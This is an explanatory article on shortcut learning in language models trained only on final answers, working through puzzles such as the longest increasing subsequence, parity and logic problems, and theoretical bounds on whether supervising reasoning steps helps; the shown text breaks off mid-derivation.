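# Shortcut learning in answer-only fine-tuning, and whether supervising the reasoning steps prevents it

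## Answer-only training, reasoning traces and shortcuts

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model fits its training data with a rule other than the one its developers intended. The rule gives right answers on problems like those in the training set, but wrong answers when the problems change in a way the intended rule would have handled. Language models are vulnerable to it because developers often fine-tune them on questions paired only with final answers. These examples are the cheapest to collect, but they do not show how to get from the question to the answer. A model trained on them that answers nearly every new problem of the same kind correctly may have learned the procedure a person would use, or a different one that gives the same answers on these problems.

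One proposed remedy is to train on the written intermediate steps alongside the answers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, argue that this forces a model to learn the real dependencies between the parts of a problem. In their experiments, models trained only on answers did well on familiar problem lengths but badly on an unfamiliar one. But adding written steps changes several things about training at once, so an improvement does not by itself show that the steps work by removing shortcuts.

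### Two ways to write a training example

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, summed over the tokens being scored.

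Pretraining does this over a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on examples of a chosen task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning keeps the loss function of pretraining but masks the prompt, which means the network still reads the question but only the tokens of the response count toward the loss. Masking is conventional but optional. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes a variant that trains on the question's tokens too.

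Take a small puzzle, the longest increasing subsequence. Given a list of numbers, cross out any of them and keep the rest in order, so that what remains rises from left to right. How long can the remainder be? For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 the answer is 3, since 3, 4, 5 survives and nothing longer does. An answer-only training example looks like this:

```
3 1 4 2 5  →  3
```

The other format puts a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, between question and answer:

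```
3 1 4 2 5  →  3: 1, best 1;  1: 1, best 1;  4: 2, best 2;
              2: 2, best 2;  5: 3, best 3;  answer 3
```

Each step in the trace gives a number from the list, the length of the longest rising selection that ends on it, and the longest length found so far. Step supervision means training a model to produce the trace along with the answer.

With question $x$ and answer $y$, the answer-only loss has a single term, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. (A marker for the end of the text usually adds another, which is of no interest here.) With a trace of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$ the loss becomes

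$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_T).$$

The last term is now easy, because the text before the answer already ends in "best 3" and the network only has to copy that digit. The difficulty is now in the earlier terms, each of which covers one small piece of the calculation. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) say that without a trace the model must learn one direct mapping from input to final answer, while with a trace it can apply the same single-step predictor repeatedly.

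A trace can be a few steps of ordinary arithmetic rather than something like a computer's log. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) gives the example of asking whether 8.9 or 8.10 is larger, which earlier systems such as GPT-4 could get wrong when they answered directly. A trace for this question rewrites 8.9 as 8.90 and compares the two numbers digit by digit.

During training, the network predicts each token of the trace from the correct preceding text, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. The criterion for success also differs. In Altabaa and colleagues' setup, training penalizes errors anywhere in the trace, but only the final answer counts at test time, so a model could write a faulty trace and still pass.

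### Compound tasks

The subsequence puzzle is a compound task, meaning its answer is built from several sub-results, each of which depends on some of the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues compare this to cooking a meal of several dishes, where the state of the pasta depends on whether the sauce is fresh or ready-made. The task is awkward because the input determines which earlier results matter. Their formal scheme has four parts.

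- The inputs $s_1, \dots, s_n$ arrive in order.
- For each step $i$ there is a set of dependencies $G_i$, which holds the earlier states that this step needs. A function of the inputs up to that point picks them out.
- The state $q_i = F(G_i, s_i)$ is the sub-result of step $i$. Where there are no dependencies, $F$ returns a constant.
- The running result $L_i = H(L_{i-1}, q_i)$ folds the new state into what came before, starting from $L_1 = q_1$. The function $H$ might be a maximum, a minimum or a sum, and the last running result is the answer.

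For the longest increasing subsequence, $G_i$ contains the states of all earlier numbers smaller than $s_i$. The function $F$ adds one to the largest of those states, or returns 1 if $G_i$ is empty, and $H$ is the maximum of all the states. The calculation for the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 is as follows.

| Step $i$ | Input $s_i$ | Smaller numbers before it, with their states | State $q_i$ | Running maximum $L_i$ |
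|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 (state 1), 1 (state 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 (state 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 (1), 1 (1), 4 (2), 2 (2) | 3 | 3 |

At step 4 the number 2 can extend only a selection that ends on 1, so its state is 1 + 1 = 2. At step 5 the number 5 exceeds every earlier number. The largest state among them is 2, so the state of 5 is 2 + 1 = 3, which is the answer.

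The last two columns agree in every row only by coincidence. Wang and colleagues print a sample trace for the list 48, 49, 26, 47, where the states are 1, 2, 1, 2 and the running maximum is 1, 2, 2, 2. The dependencies also differ, since the fourth number builds on the third in their list and on the second in the table above. Their trace includes these dependencies. For example, the step for 49 gives the earlier number 48 and its state before the new state. The trace shown earlier for 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 omits them, so it has a coarser granularity, meaning that it shows less of the intermediate work.

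### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It sorts the rules a network might implement by how widely they work. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from a different distribution, where the intended solution still works.

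Their toy example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. People use shape. A fully connected network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the class. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it processes all parts of an image the same way. The shortcuts a model takes therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data.

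In those pictures, position has a spurious correlation with the category, meaning a statistical link that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. The equivalent in text can be trivial. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a date, which is a spurious feature if correct answers in the training set tend to contain one but correctness does not depend on it. Larger models still have this problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models of that year relied on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, though it did not examine models trained on reasoning traces.

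Question answering provides an early, well-documented case of shortcuts in multi-step tasks. HotpotQA contains 113,000 questions, each meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied a version in which the model receives those two articles mixed with eight distractors. One question asks what the football body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The intended route is to find that his father is Peter Schmeichel, then that the IFFHS voted Peter the world's best goalkeeper. But only one of the ten documents mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote, so a model can match those words and read off the answer without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 random questions of the type where one fact leads to the next, and found a shortcut like this in 26 of them.

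To test whether models used this shortcut, Jiang and Bansal added documents that satisfy the word match but give a false answer, such as one in which somebody else is the world's best defender. The true answer stays valid. A strong model of the time matched the reference answer exactly on 42.32% of the original questions and 26.67% of the altered ones. Some of that fall could reflect harder reading, since the new documents resemble the real evidence more closely than the old distractors did, but a further experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation. When Jiang and Bansal trained the same model to mark the sentences that hold the evidence as well as give the answer, its score on the original questions barely changed (43.12%), while its score on the altered ones rose to 34.00%. Supervising an intermediate result seems to have weakened the shortcut. However, the same addition slightly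 lowered the altered-question score of a second model, which they had designed to read the question in two stages, from 34.71% to 32.30%.

A shortcut can use relevant features in the wrong way, rather than relying on an irrelevant one like a date. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) makes this point about a puzzle in which a model must find a path through a graph. In compound tasks this is arguably the more natural case, because nearly everything in the input has some bearing on the answer.

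### Why a familiar test cannot reveal a shortcut

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data and test the model on it. This test is in-distribution because its problems come from the same source as the training problems. An out-of-distribution test uses problems generated or selected differently, for instance with longer lists or without a cue that hints at the answer.

Here $f$ is the intended rule, $g$ is the rule the model has learned, and $D$ is the distribution of training problems. On problems from $D$, $g$'s accuracy is lower than $f$'s by exactly the probability that the two rules disagree. If this probability is zero, no test drawn from $D$ can distinguish them, however large it is. If they disagree on one problem in a thousand, a test of 500 problems still has about a 60% chance of including no problem on which they disagree.

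One shortcut for the subsequence puzzle is to count how often a number is larger than its left neighbour and then add one. On 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 there are two such rises, from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 5, so the rule gives 3, which is correct. The rule is also correct for all six orderings of three different numbers. If all the training lists have three numbers, a model could therefore adopt this rule and score 100% on new three-number lists, and more training data of this kind would not help. With four numbers, the rule fails on two of the 24 orderings. One of these is the ordering of 48, 49, 26, 47, where the rule gives 3 and the right answer is 2.

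Researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as common in deep learning, where the same training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that in-distribution scores cannot be used to pick the model that will do best out of distribution without further assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual training methods favour simple functions, and a shortcut is often simpler than the intended rule, so training will not necessarily find the intended rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) frames this idea in terms of the length of competing explanations.

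An out-of-distribution test can expose a shortcut only if its problems break the correlation that the model relies on. The problems also need undisputed correct answers. Compound tasks are convenient because a short program can compute the correct answer for a list of any length, which is one reason so much of the evidence on this subject comes from small artificial puzzles.

### Three explanations for a benefit from written steps

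Suppose that step supervision does improve a model's results. There are at least three possible reasons.

- **Shortcuts ruled out.** A rule that reaches the right answer by the wrong route will get intermediate steps wrong, so training on those steps pushes the model away from it.
- **More computation.** A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has a fixed number of layers, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that writing out steps lets it carry out serial calculations that it could not otherwise fit in.
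- **More information per example.** A trace tells the learner more about the target rule than a bare answer does, and Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove for a broad class of rules that the number of examples needed under step supervision does not grow with the length of the trace.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If only information matters, an answer-only model should catch up on familiar problems once it has enough examples. If computation is the limit, the model should do poorly even on familiar problems when they need many sequential steps, and extra computation without written steps should help. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses methods that add such steps inside the network's hidden states. If shortcuts are the cause, the model should do well on familiar problems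 and fail on changed ones, and more familiar examples should make little difference.

The shortcut explanation also depends on what the trace contains. On lists of three numbers, a trace that records only the running maximum would not rule out the counting rule, because the count matches the running maximum after every number. A trace that records the states would rule it out, because for the list 2, 3, 1 the third state is 1 but the count is 2.

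In practice the explanations are hard to distinguish, partly because one can cause another. For example, a network with too few layers to compute the intended rule in a single pass can only learn an approximation, which is a shortcut if it works only on the training problems.

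## When a compound task admits a shortcut

Even a network with enough layers to compute the intended rule may learn a different one. For this to produce a shortcut that anyone can observe, three conditions have to hold:

- The training problems leave more than one rule consistent with their answers. If they covered every possible input, any rule that fitted them all would give the intended answer everywhere.
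- Some wrong rule is simpler for the learner than the intended one. Otherwise there is no particular reason for training to end at the wrong rule.
- The test includes problems where the feature behind the wrong rule no longer predicts the answer.

Counting the rises in lists of three numbers can meet all of these conditions if experimenters then test the model on longer lists. They can check what their training and test problems contain, but simplicity is harder to determine because it depends on the learner.

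### Shortcuts as short descriptions

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* makes simplicity precise by giving every rule $f$ a length $|f|$ in bits. Any coding scheme will do, as long as the lengths satisfy

$$\sum_f 2^{-|f|} \le 1.$$

This constraint, the Kraft inequality, allows at most $2^k$ rules to have a description length of $k$ bits or less. For a neural network, the length could be the number of bits needed to store its parameters.

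The paper's idealized learner picks the shortest rule that gives the right answer on every training input. A shortcut is a rule that agrees with the target rule $f^*$ on all of those inputs and has a shorter description than $f^*$. Rules that give the same output on every possible input count as having the same length, however they are written, so a shortcut must differ from $f^*$ on at least one input. That input may never appear in a test. The paper's experiments and its main theorem on shortcuts concern reasoning traces, but the definition applies equally to answer-only training.

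On familiar problems, a preference for short rules does no harm. Suppose the learner sees $n$ independent training examples from a distribution $D$ and picks the rule $\hat f$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error rate on new problems from $D$ satisfies

$$\text{error}(\hat f) \;\le\; \frac{|\hat f| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n} \;\le\; \frac{|f^*| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof is a union bound over rules. A rule with error rate $p$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-np}$. Each rule $f$ has its own threshold, $(|f| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. A rule whose error rate exceeds its threshold fits all the examples with probability at most $\delta\, 2^{-|f|}$. By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$ over all rules. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule that fits the data has an error rate no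 higher than its threshold. The second inequality holds because the target also fits the data, so the shortest fitting rule cannot be longer than the target.

Suppose the target takes 1,000 bits and the shortcut 200, with 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.01$. The bound on the error rate is then 0.70% for the target's length and 0.14% for the shortcut's, so the guarantee is better for the shortcut. Letting the learner consider more rules raises the bound only slightly. If all rules in the set have equal length, a set with a million times as many rules adds about 20 bits, which here raises the bound by 0.014 percentage points. But the bound covers only problems from $D$ and doesn't limit the error rate anywhere else.

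The paper gives two small examples. In one, the task is to recognize strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, such as 000111. Training covers every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 are positive, so a lookup table that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else fits the training data perfectly. The intended rule has to check the order of the symbols and compare the lengths of the two blocks, which can take longer to describe than a list of two strings. The table wrongly rejects every longer positive string.

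A test on random strings could easily miss this. Only one of the 64 strings of six symbols, 000111, is balanced, so the table would score about 98% on random strings of that length. A test therefore needs to include balanced strings deliberately. Longer training strings make the table less attractive because the table grows while the description of the general rule stays the same length. For example, a list of all balanced strings of up to 40 symbols has 20 entries and 420 symbols.

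The other example uses graphs with two marked nodes, $s$ and $t$. In the positive training examples, $s$ and $t$ lie at opposite points of a single cycle, while in the negative ones they lie on separate cycles. The intended rule is to check that $s$ and $t$ share a cycle and that the distance between them is half its length. The shortcut is to check only whether a path connects them. If $s$ and $t$ are adjacent on a six-node cycle, the shortcut gives a positive answer but the intended rule gives a negative one.

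More training data of the same kind would not help here, because connectivity fits the label of every such graph, however large. Different examples would help, such as connected graphs with a negative label. The shortcut also uses a relevant feature, since $s$ and $t$ must be connected for the label to be positive.

This definition explains why a network could learn a shortcut, but it does not predict which shortcut the network will learn. Gradient descent does not search the rules that fit the training data for the shortest one, and it is unclear which coding scheme would best match the rules that a transformer learns easily.

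### List length as a cue

In the subsequence puzzle, a model can get many answers right using only the length of the list. Four different numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, and 13 of those orderings have a longest increasing subsequence of length 2. If the order is random, a model that always answers 2 is right 54% of the time without comparing any numbers. With ten numbers, the same answer is right for only 16,795 of the 3,628,800 orderings.

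| Correct answer | Share of orderings, four numbers | Share of orderings, ten numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | below 0.1% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 15.7% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 44.2% |
| 5 or more | none | 39.6% |

Wang and colleagues trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested on lists of 10. The best constant guess for a list of 10 is 4, but a model trained only on other lengths has no direct evidence of that.

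Always answering 2 is an easy rule to start with, but it is wrong on 11 of the 24 orderings, so it is not a shortcut in the strict sense. A better rule is to count the rises and add one, which fails on only two orderings. A model that stores those two as exceptions gets all 24 right without working out the state of any number. It would do badly on ten numbers, because one plus the number of rises averages 5.5 while the correct answer averages 4.3.

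Lists of 16 numbers, by contrast, have about 21 trillion orderings, far too many for a model to store the exceptions one by one. A model that does well on new lists of this length must use a procedure that works for most of them, and the intended rule is an obvious candidate. That rule also covers both training lengths, so it should have a shorter description than two unrelated rules, one for each length. Anyone arguing that training favours a length-based shortcut therefore has to show that the intended rule is hard for the network in some way other than description length.

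### The length-classifier construction

An earlier version of Wang and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, included a theoretical argument for length-based shortcuts, a construction describing how a transformer could implement one. In the abstract, they went as far as to say that compound tasks "inherently permit shortcuts" when the training data contain only questions and answers.

Suppose the training lists have either $n_1$ or $n_2$ numbers. The network first detects the length of its input list, using a fixed number of attention heads, the components that let a transformer combine information from different positions in the text. It then memorizes patterns tied to positions in lists of that length. This takes $O(\max(n_1, n_2))$ layers, meaning the number of layers grows at most in proportion to the length of the longer list.

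A network that worked this way would have no useful method for a third length, which fits the failure Wang and colleagues observed. But the construction is weak evidence that their networks worked this way. At one layer per position, it needs 16 layers for the subsequence puzzle and 40 for their path-counting task, which asks how many routes lead to a given position when some positions are forbidden. The networks they trained on these two tasks had six layers. The $O$ notation leaves the constant factor open, so the smaller networks don't contradict the construction, but the argument doesn't show that the shortcut fits into six layers.

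The argument also compares the shortcut with the wrong alternative. Wang and colleagues called the shortcut more efficient than memorizing every possible question-answer pair, which may be true, but the relevant question is whether it is simpler than the intended rule. A network with a layer for every position could plausibly compute one state per layer in the intended order, so the shortcut has no clear advantage at the depth the construction needs.

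The construction also doesn't explain how memorized position patterns would produce correct answers for new lists of 16 numbers, and the networks got most of these right. Even if it did, it would show only that some setting of the parameters implements the shortcut. Experiments would still be needed to test whether training produces that setting.

The word "inherently" is too strong, because whether a length-based shortcut fits depends on the training lists. Far fewer such shortcuts would fit a dataset with lists of every length from 4 to 16.

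Wang and colleagues no longer make this claim in the abstract of the version published in March 2026, and the current preprint leaves out the length-classifier construction. The main experimental results are the same in the earlier and current preprints, so the failure on unfamiliar lengths still stands, but it needs another explanation.

### Parity, and shortcuts that are correct

Wang and colleagues took some of their inspiration from work that uses the word "shortcut" differently. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied machines that have a fixed set of states and read one input at a time. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the current input:

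$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

This is a particularly simple compound task because each sub-result needs only the one before it. The simplest interesting case is parity. The state is a single bit that starts at 0. An input of 1 flips the bit, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
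| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The step-by-step method computes the states in order, flipping the bit at each 1 in the input. For an input of length $T$ this takes $T$ steps, so a transformer that did one step per layer would need $T$ layers. But the state is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd, so a single layer can compute it. Attention adds up all the 1s so far at once, and the feedforward part of the layer, which processes each position separately, works out whether the total is odd.

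Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that reproduces the machine's states exactly on every input of length $T$, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than $T$. Such a shortcut reduces computation without losing accuracy at length $T$.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that such shortcuts always exist for machines with finitely many states. Each input acts as a function that turns one state into another, and neighbouring functions can be combined in pairs. A hundred inputs become 50 combined functions, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so seven rounds replace a hundred steps. For a large class of machines, including parity, the number of layers does not need to grow with the length of the input.

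Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds these solutions, which is a separate question from whether they exist. They trained transformers modelled on GPT-2 on 19 such machines, with 100 inputs per sequence and between 1 and 16 layers. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences, although training was unstable and results varied a lot between runs. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because the networks saw at most a million sequences and there are about $10^{30}$ binary sequences of length 100.

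The same networks were trained on sequences in which 0s and 1s were equally likely. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy on parity fell, and it fell further as the proportion moved away from one half. A likely reason is that the networks count the 1s, and the feedforward part then has to learn for each total whether it is odd. It can only learn this for totals that occur in training. A sequence of 100 fair coin flips has 80 or more heads less than once in a billion times, so training data made of such sequences will practically never include a total that high. The networks' accuracy at each number of 1s supported this explanation. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences, and changing how the network represents positions only partly helped.

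A network that computes parity by counting can have a shortcut in both senses of the word. Counting is a valid method, and a network that could tell odd from even for every total would never fail. But if it has learned odd and even only for the totals in its training data, it has a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. According to Liu and colleagues, the network depends on an intermediate variable, the count, that the step-by-step method does not use, so it also depends on how well the training data cover that variable.

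Which solution is simple here also depends heavily on the architecture. A shallow transformer can easily use attention to add up many positions at once, but it has difficulty flipping a bit a hundred times in a row. A recurrent network reads one input at a time and carries a state forward, so flipping the bit is its natural solution. The recurrent networks that Liu and colleagues trained kept perfect accuracy when these tests changed the proportions and lengths.

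In the main experiments, the networks learned from the correct state at every position, not just the final one. Even with this supervision of every intermediate result, they learned a solution that failed on unfamiliar totals. As with the running maximum in lists of three numbers, the labels never contradict the shortcut, because counting gives the right state at every position as long as the totals are familiar.

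However, these networks produced all the states in parallel, whereas a model that writes a reasoning trace reads its earlier states before giving the next one. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write the states one after another, and also biased attention towards recent positions, the transformers stayed accurate on changed proportions and longer sequences. This suggests that reading the previous state is important, but the experiment combined two changes, so the result can't be attributed to the written steps alone.

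### Statistical features in logic problems

Parity with fair coin flips is unusual in that simple cues reveal almost nothing about the answer. A network that sees all but one of the inputs still has only an even chance of guessing the final state. In most tasks, such cues reveal more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that logic problems contain cues that no ordinary way of generating the problems will remove.

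Zhang and colleagues used answer-only training to teach BERT, an early pretrained transformer from Google, to read a logic problem and output true or false. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a query. For example, the facts might be that Alice is kind and tall, the rules might be "if kind, then calm" and "if calm and tall, then brave", and the query might ask whether Alice is brave. The answer is true, and proving it takes two steps. The problems use between 5 and 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and they need up to six steps.

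BERT can represent the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first applies the problem's rules once to everything proved so far. This version solves every problem that needs up to ten steps, so if a trained BERT fails on six-step problems, a lack of layers is not the reason.

Two methods generated the training problems. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and then computes the answer. The answers-first method decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce any problem in the space. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, by the number of steps a problem needs. In the "balanced" data, the number of rules no longer predicts the answer for most problems.

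| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Rules-first, balanced | Answers-first | 99.6 | 99.6 | 93.1 | 68.1 |

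Training on both kinds of problem did not solve this. The resulting model scored 95.6% on new six-step problems of the same kinds, but only 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the answers-first method.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the failure to the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. This correlation follows from the logic itself, whereas many spurious correlations in text datasets come from annotators' careless habits. Its strength depends on how the problems are generated, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes when that method changes.

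To test whether BERT used the cue, they built the balanced dataset by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on six-step problems from the balanced set, down from 95.5%. Training on the balanced data instead raised accuracy on the answers-first problems, from 57.3% to 68.1% at six steps. The cue therefore affected what BERT learned, but most of the gap remained, and the experiment does not show how much of the remainder comes from other cues.

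Removing several cues at once soon requires many more initial problems. Suppose a share $p$ of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and $p$ is above one half. Balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, which leaves a fraction $2(1-p)$ of the original. Keeping the dataset at its original size therefore takes at least $1/(2(1-p))$ times as many initial problems.

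Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so getting an equal number of true and false problems means generating about 5.5 times as many as are kept. Zhang and colleagues then narrowed this group to problems whose rules and facts contain a certain average number of adjectives. Of these, 97.5% were true, which raised the factor to 20. When the problems also had exactly 58 rules, 99.1% were true and the factor was 55.6. These factors are lower bounds, because each covers only one combination of values and other combinations may be more lopsided. One could also measure many other features, including some that nobody would think of.

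This is good evidence that generating problems at random and discarding the surplus will not produce a logic dataset free of cues, but weaker evidence that no method will. For example, building problems in pairs with the same numbers of facts and rules but opposite answers would balance those features without discarding anything. Zhang and colleagues did not test such pairs, which could still contain subtler cues.

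The logic problems also show that a wrong rule does not have to fit the training data perfectly. Either method can generate every problem in the space, so unlimited data from either would include counterexamples to any wrong rule. But BERT trained on about half a million problems, and rules that were nearly right on those were enough for high scores.

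## Theoretical reasons why supervising the steps could help

BERT was trained only on final answers in those experiments, so training did not penalize a rule that reached the correct "true" or "false" through faulty reasoning. Theorists have proposed several reasons why training on the steps as well should help. Some concern problems that differ from the training problems in ways that make shortcuts fail, while others predict an improvement even on problems like those in training, with no shortcut to remove.

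### Familiar steps in unfamiliar problems

A new problem may consist entirely of steps the model has already learned. Liang and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German, and now has to translate English into German. If it writes out the French first, it needs only those two steps, even though it was never trained on English sentences paired with German ones.

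Their theorem covers problems of $T$ steps for which the training data contain no complete traces and no question-answer pairs, only examples of the single steps. Let $e_i$ be the probability that the model gets step $i$ wrong when all the text before that step is correct. The core of the theorem is that

$$P(\text{wrong final answer}) \;\le\; e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_T.$$

If the final answer is wrong, some step was the first to go wrong. The model's text matched the correct trace until then, so the model made this first mistake when all the text before it was correct. The probability of a first mistake at step $i$ is therefore at most $e_i$, and adding up these probabilities gives the bound. Error rates under teacher forcing thus bound the probability of a wrong final answer when the model generates from its own output, as long as it always writes its most probable token.

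If each step has a 1% error rate, the answer to a ten-step problem is wrong at most 10% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and later steps never repair them, the exact figure is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, which is close to this upper bound. At a hundred steps, the bound rises to 100% and rules nothing out, while 63% of answers would be wrong under the same assumptions.

Liang and colleagues state the theorem for the loss instead of the error rate:

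$$R_{\text{final}} \;\le\; \frac{B\,w}{\ln 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i.$$

Here $R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$, $w$ is the number of tokens per step, and $B$ is the cap on a single token's loss. The constant comes from the smallest loss a mistake can produce. If the most probable token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least $\ln 2$, and the average loss over the step's $w$ tokens is at least $(\ln 2)/w$. A model with a low loss on every step therefore cannot make many mistakes.

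The constant does not grow with the number of steps, but it can be large. Suppose the loss is capped by treating any probability below 1% as 1%, which makes $B$ about 4.6, and the average loss is 0.01 on each of ten steps. With one token per step, the bound on the final loss is 0.66, about the loss from guessing evenly between two tokens. With ten tokens per step, the bound is 6.6, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed $B$.

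No analysis could remove the sum over steps for every task. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which one mistake sets a flag that spoils every later step. As long as errors are rare, the final error in this task grows in proportion to the number of steps.

The losses $R_i$ are averages over all possible examples, but training uses only $n$ examples of each step. This adds an estimation term proportional to $\sqrt{T/n}$. One network handles all $T$ steps, so the analysis can pool their $nT$ examples. The error in the average loss then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nT}$, and multiplying by $T$ to convert the average to a sum gives $\sqrt{T/n}$. Analysing each step separately would give the larger term $T/\sqrt{n}$.

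Going from 10 steps to 40 therefore doubles the term if every step keeps its own $n$ examples. If the total number of examples stays the same, each step gets a quarter as many and the term quadruples. Even with a million examples of each of ten one-token steps, the same cap and 95% confidence, sampling error alone adds 0.86 to the bound on the final loss, and a term for the network's flexibility raises the bound further. So the theorem shows how the need for data grows with the number of steps, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will work.

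### When the steps change too

So far, each step in the test has come from the same distribution as in training. If step $i$ comes from a distribution $Q_i$ in training and a different one, $D_i$, in the test, the bound gains another term, with the same constant in front of it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \;\sup_{\psi}\; \bigl| R_{D_i}(\psi) - R_{Q_i}(\psi) \bigr|.$$

The supremum is the largest change in loss on this step between training and test, taken over every network $\psi$ in the class under consideration. When it is large, a model can still learn a shortcut even though its steps are supervised. In the subsequence puzzle, finding the state of the tenth number means comparing it with nine earlier ones. A model trained only on lists of four has never compared a number with more than three others, so low training losses are little evidence of how it will do on this step.

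Training on lists of 16 as well would make comparisons with nine earlier numbers familiar. But the class may include a network that reads the list's length from the question and applies a different rule to the steps for each length. Its loss could jump at an unfamiliar length, which would make the extra term large even if training would never produce such a network. The theorem can rule out a step-level shortcut only if no network in the class can distinguish steps at familiar lengths from steps at unfamiliar ones, or if there is another reason to exclude the networks whose loss jumps.

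The theorem also requires the text before each step to contain everything the step depends on. A trace that drops a needed intermediate result breaks this condition, and in Liang and colleagues' experiments models did worse with such traces. The theorem explains how a model with written steps could succeed on new combinations, but it gives no lower bound on the error of an answer-only model, so it doesn't prove that such a model must fail.

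### Long traces that contain short ones

Wang and colleagues make a different argument, about changes of length. In a compound task, each state depends only on the inputs up to that point, so the states of a short problem are also the first states of any longer problem that begins with the same inputs. For example, the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 has the states 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, and the shorter list 3, 1, 4 has the states 1, 1, 2. This part of the argument is correct, and it does not apply to bare answers, because the answer to a long problem does not contain the answers to the shorter problems inside it.

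From this they conclude that traces shrink the gap between training and test problems. They measure the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the test distribution and $Q$ the training distribution. It is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if the test contains anything that has zero probability in training. Their theorem states that

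$$D_{\text{trace}} \;\le\; (1 - c)\, D_{\text{answer}}, \qquad c = \frac{m_2}{m_3\, k^{n_3}}.$$

The coverage $c$ is meant to be the probability that the states of a test problem match the start of some longer training trace. There are $m_2$ training problems of the longer length and $m_3$ test problems of length $n_3$, and each input is one of $k$ symbols.

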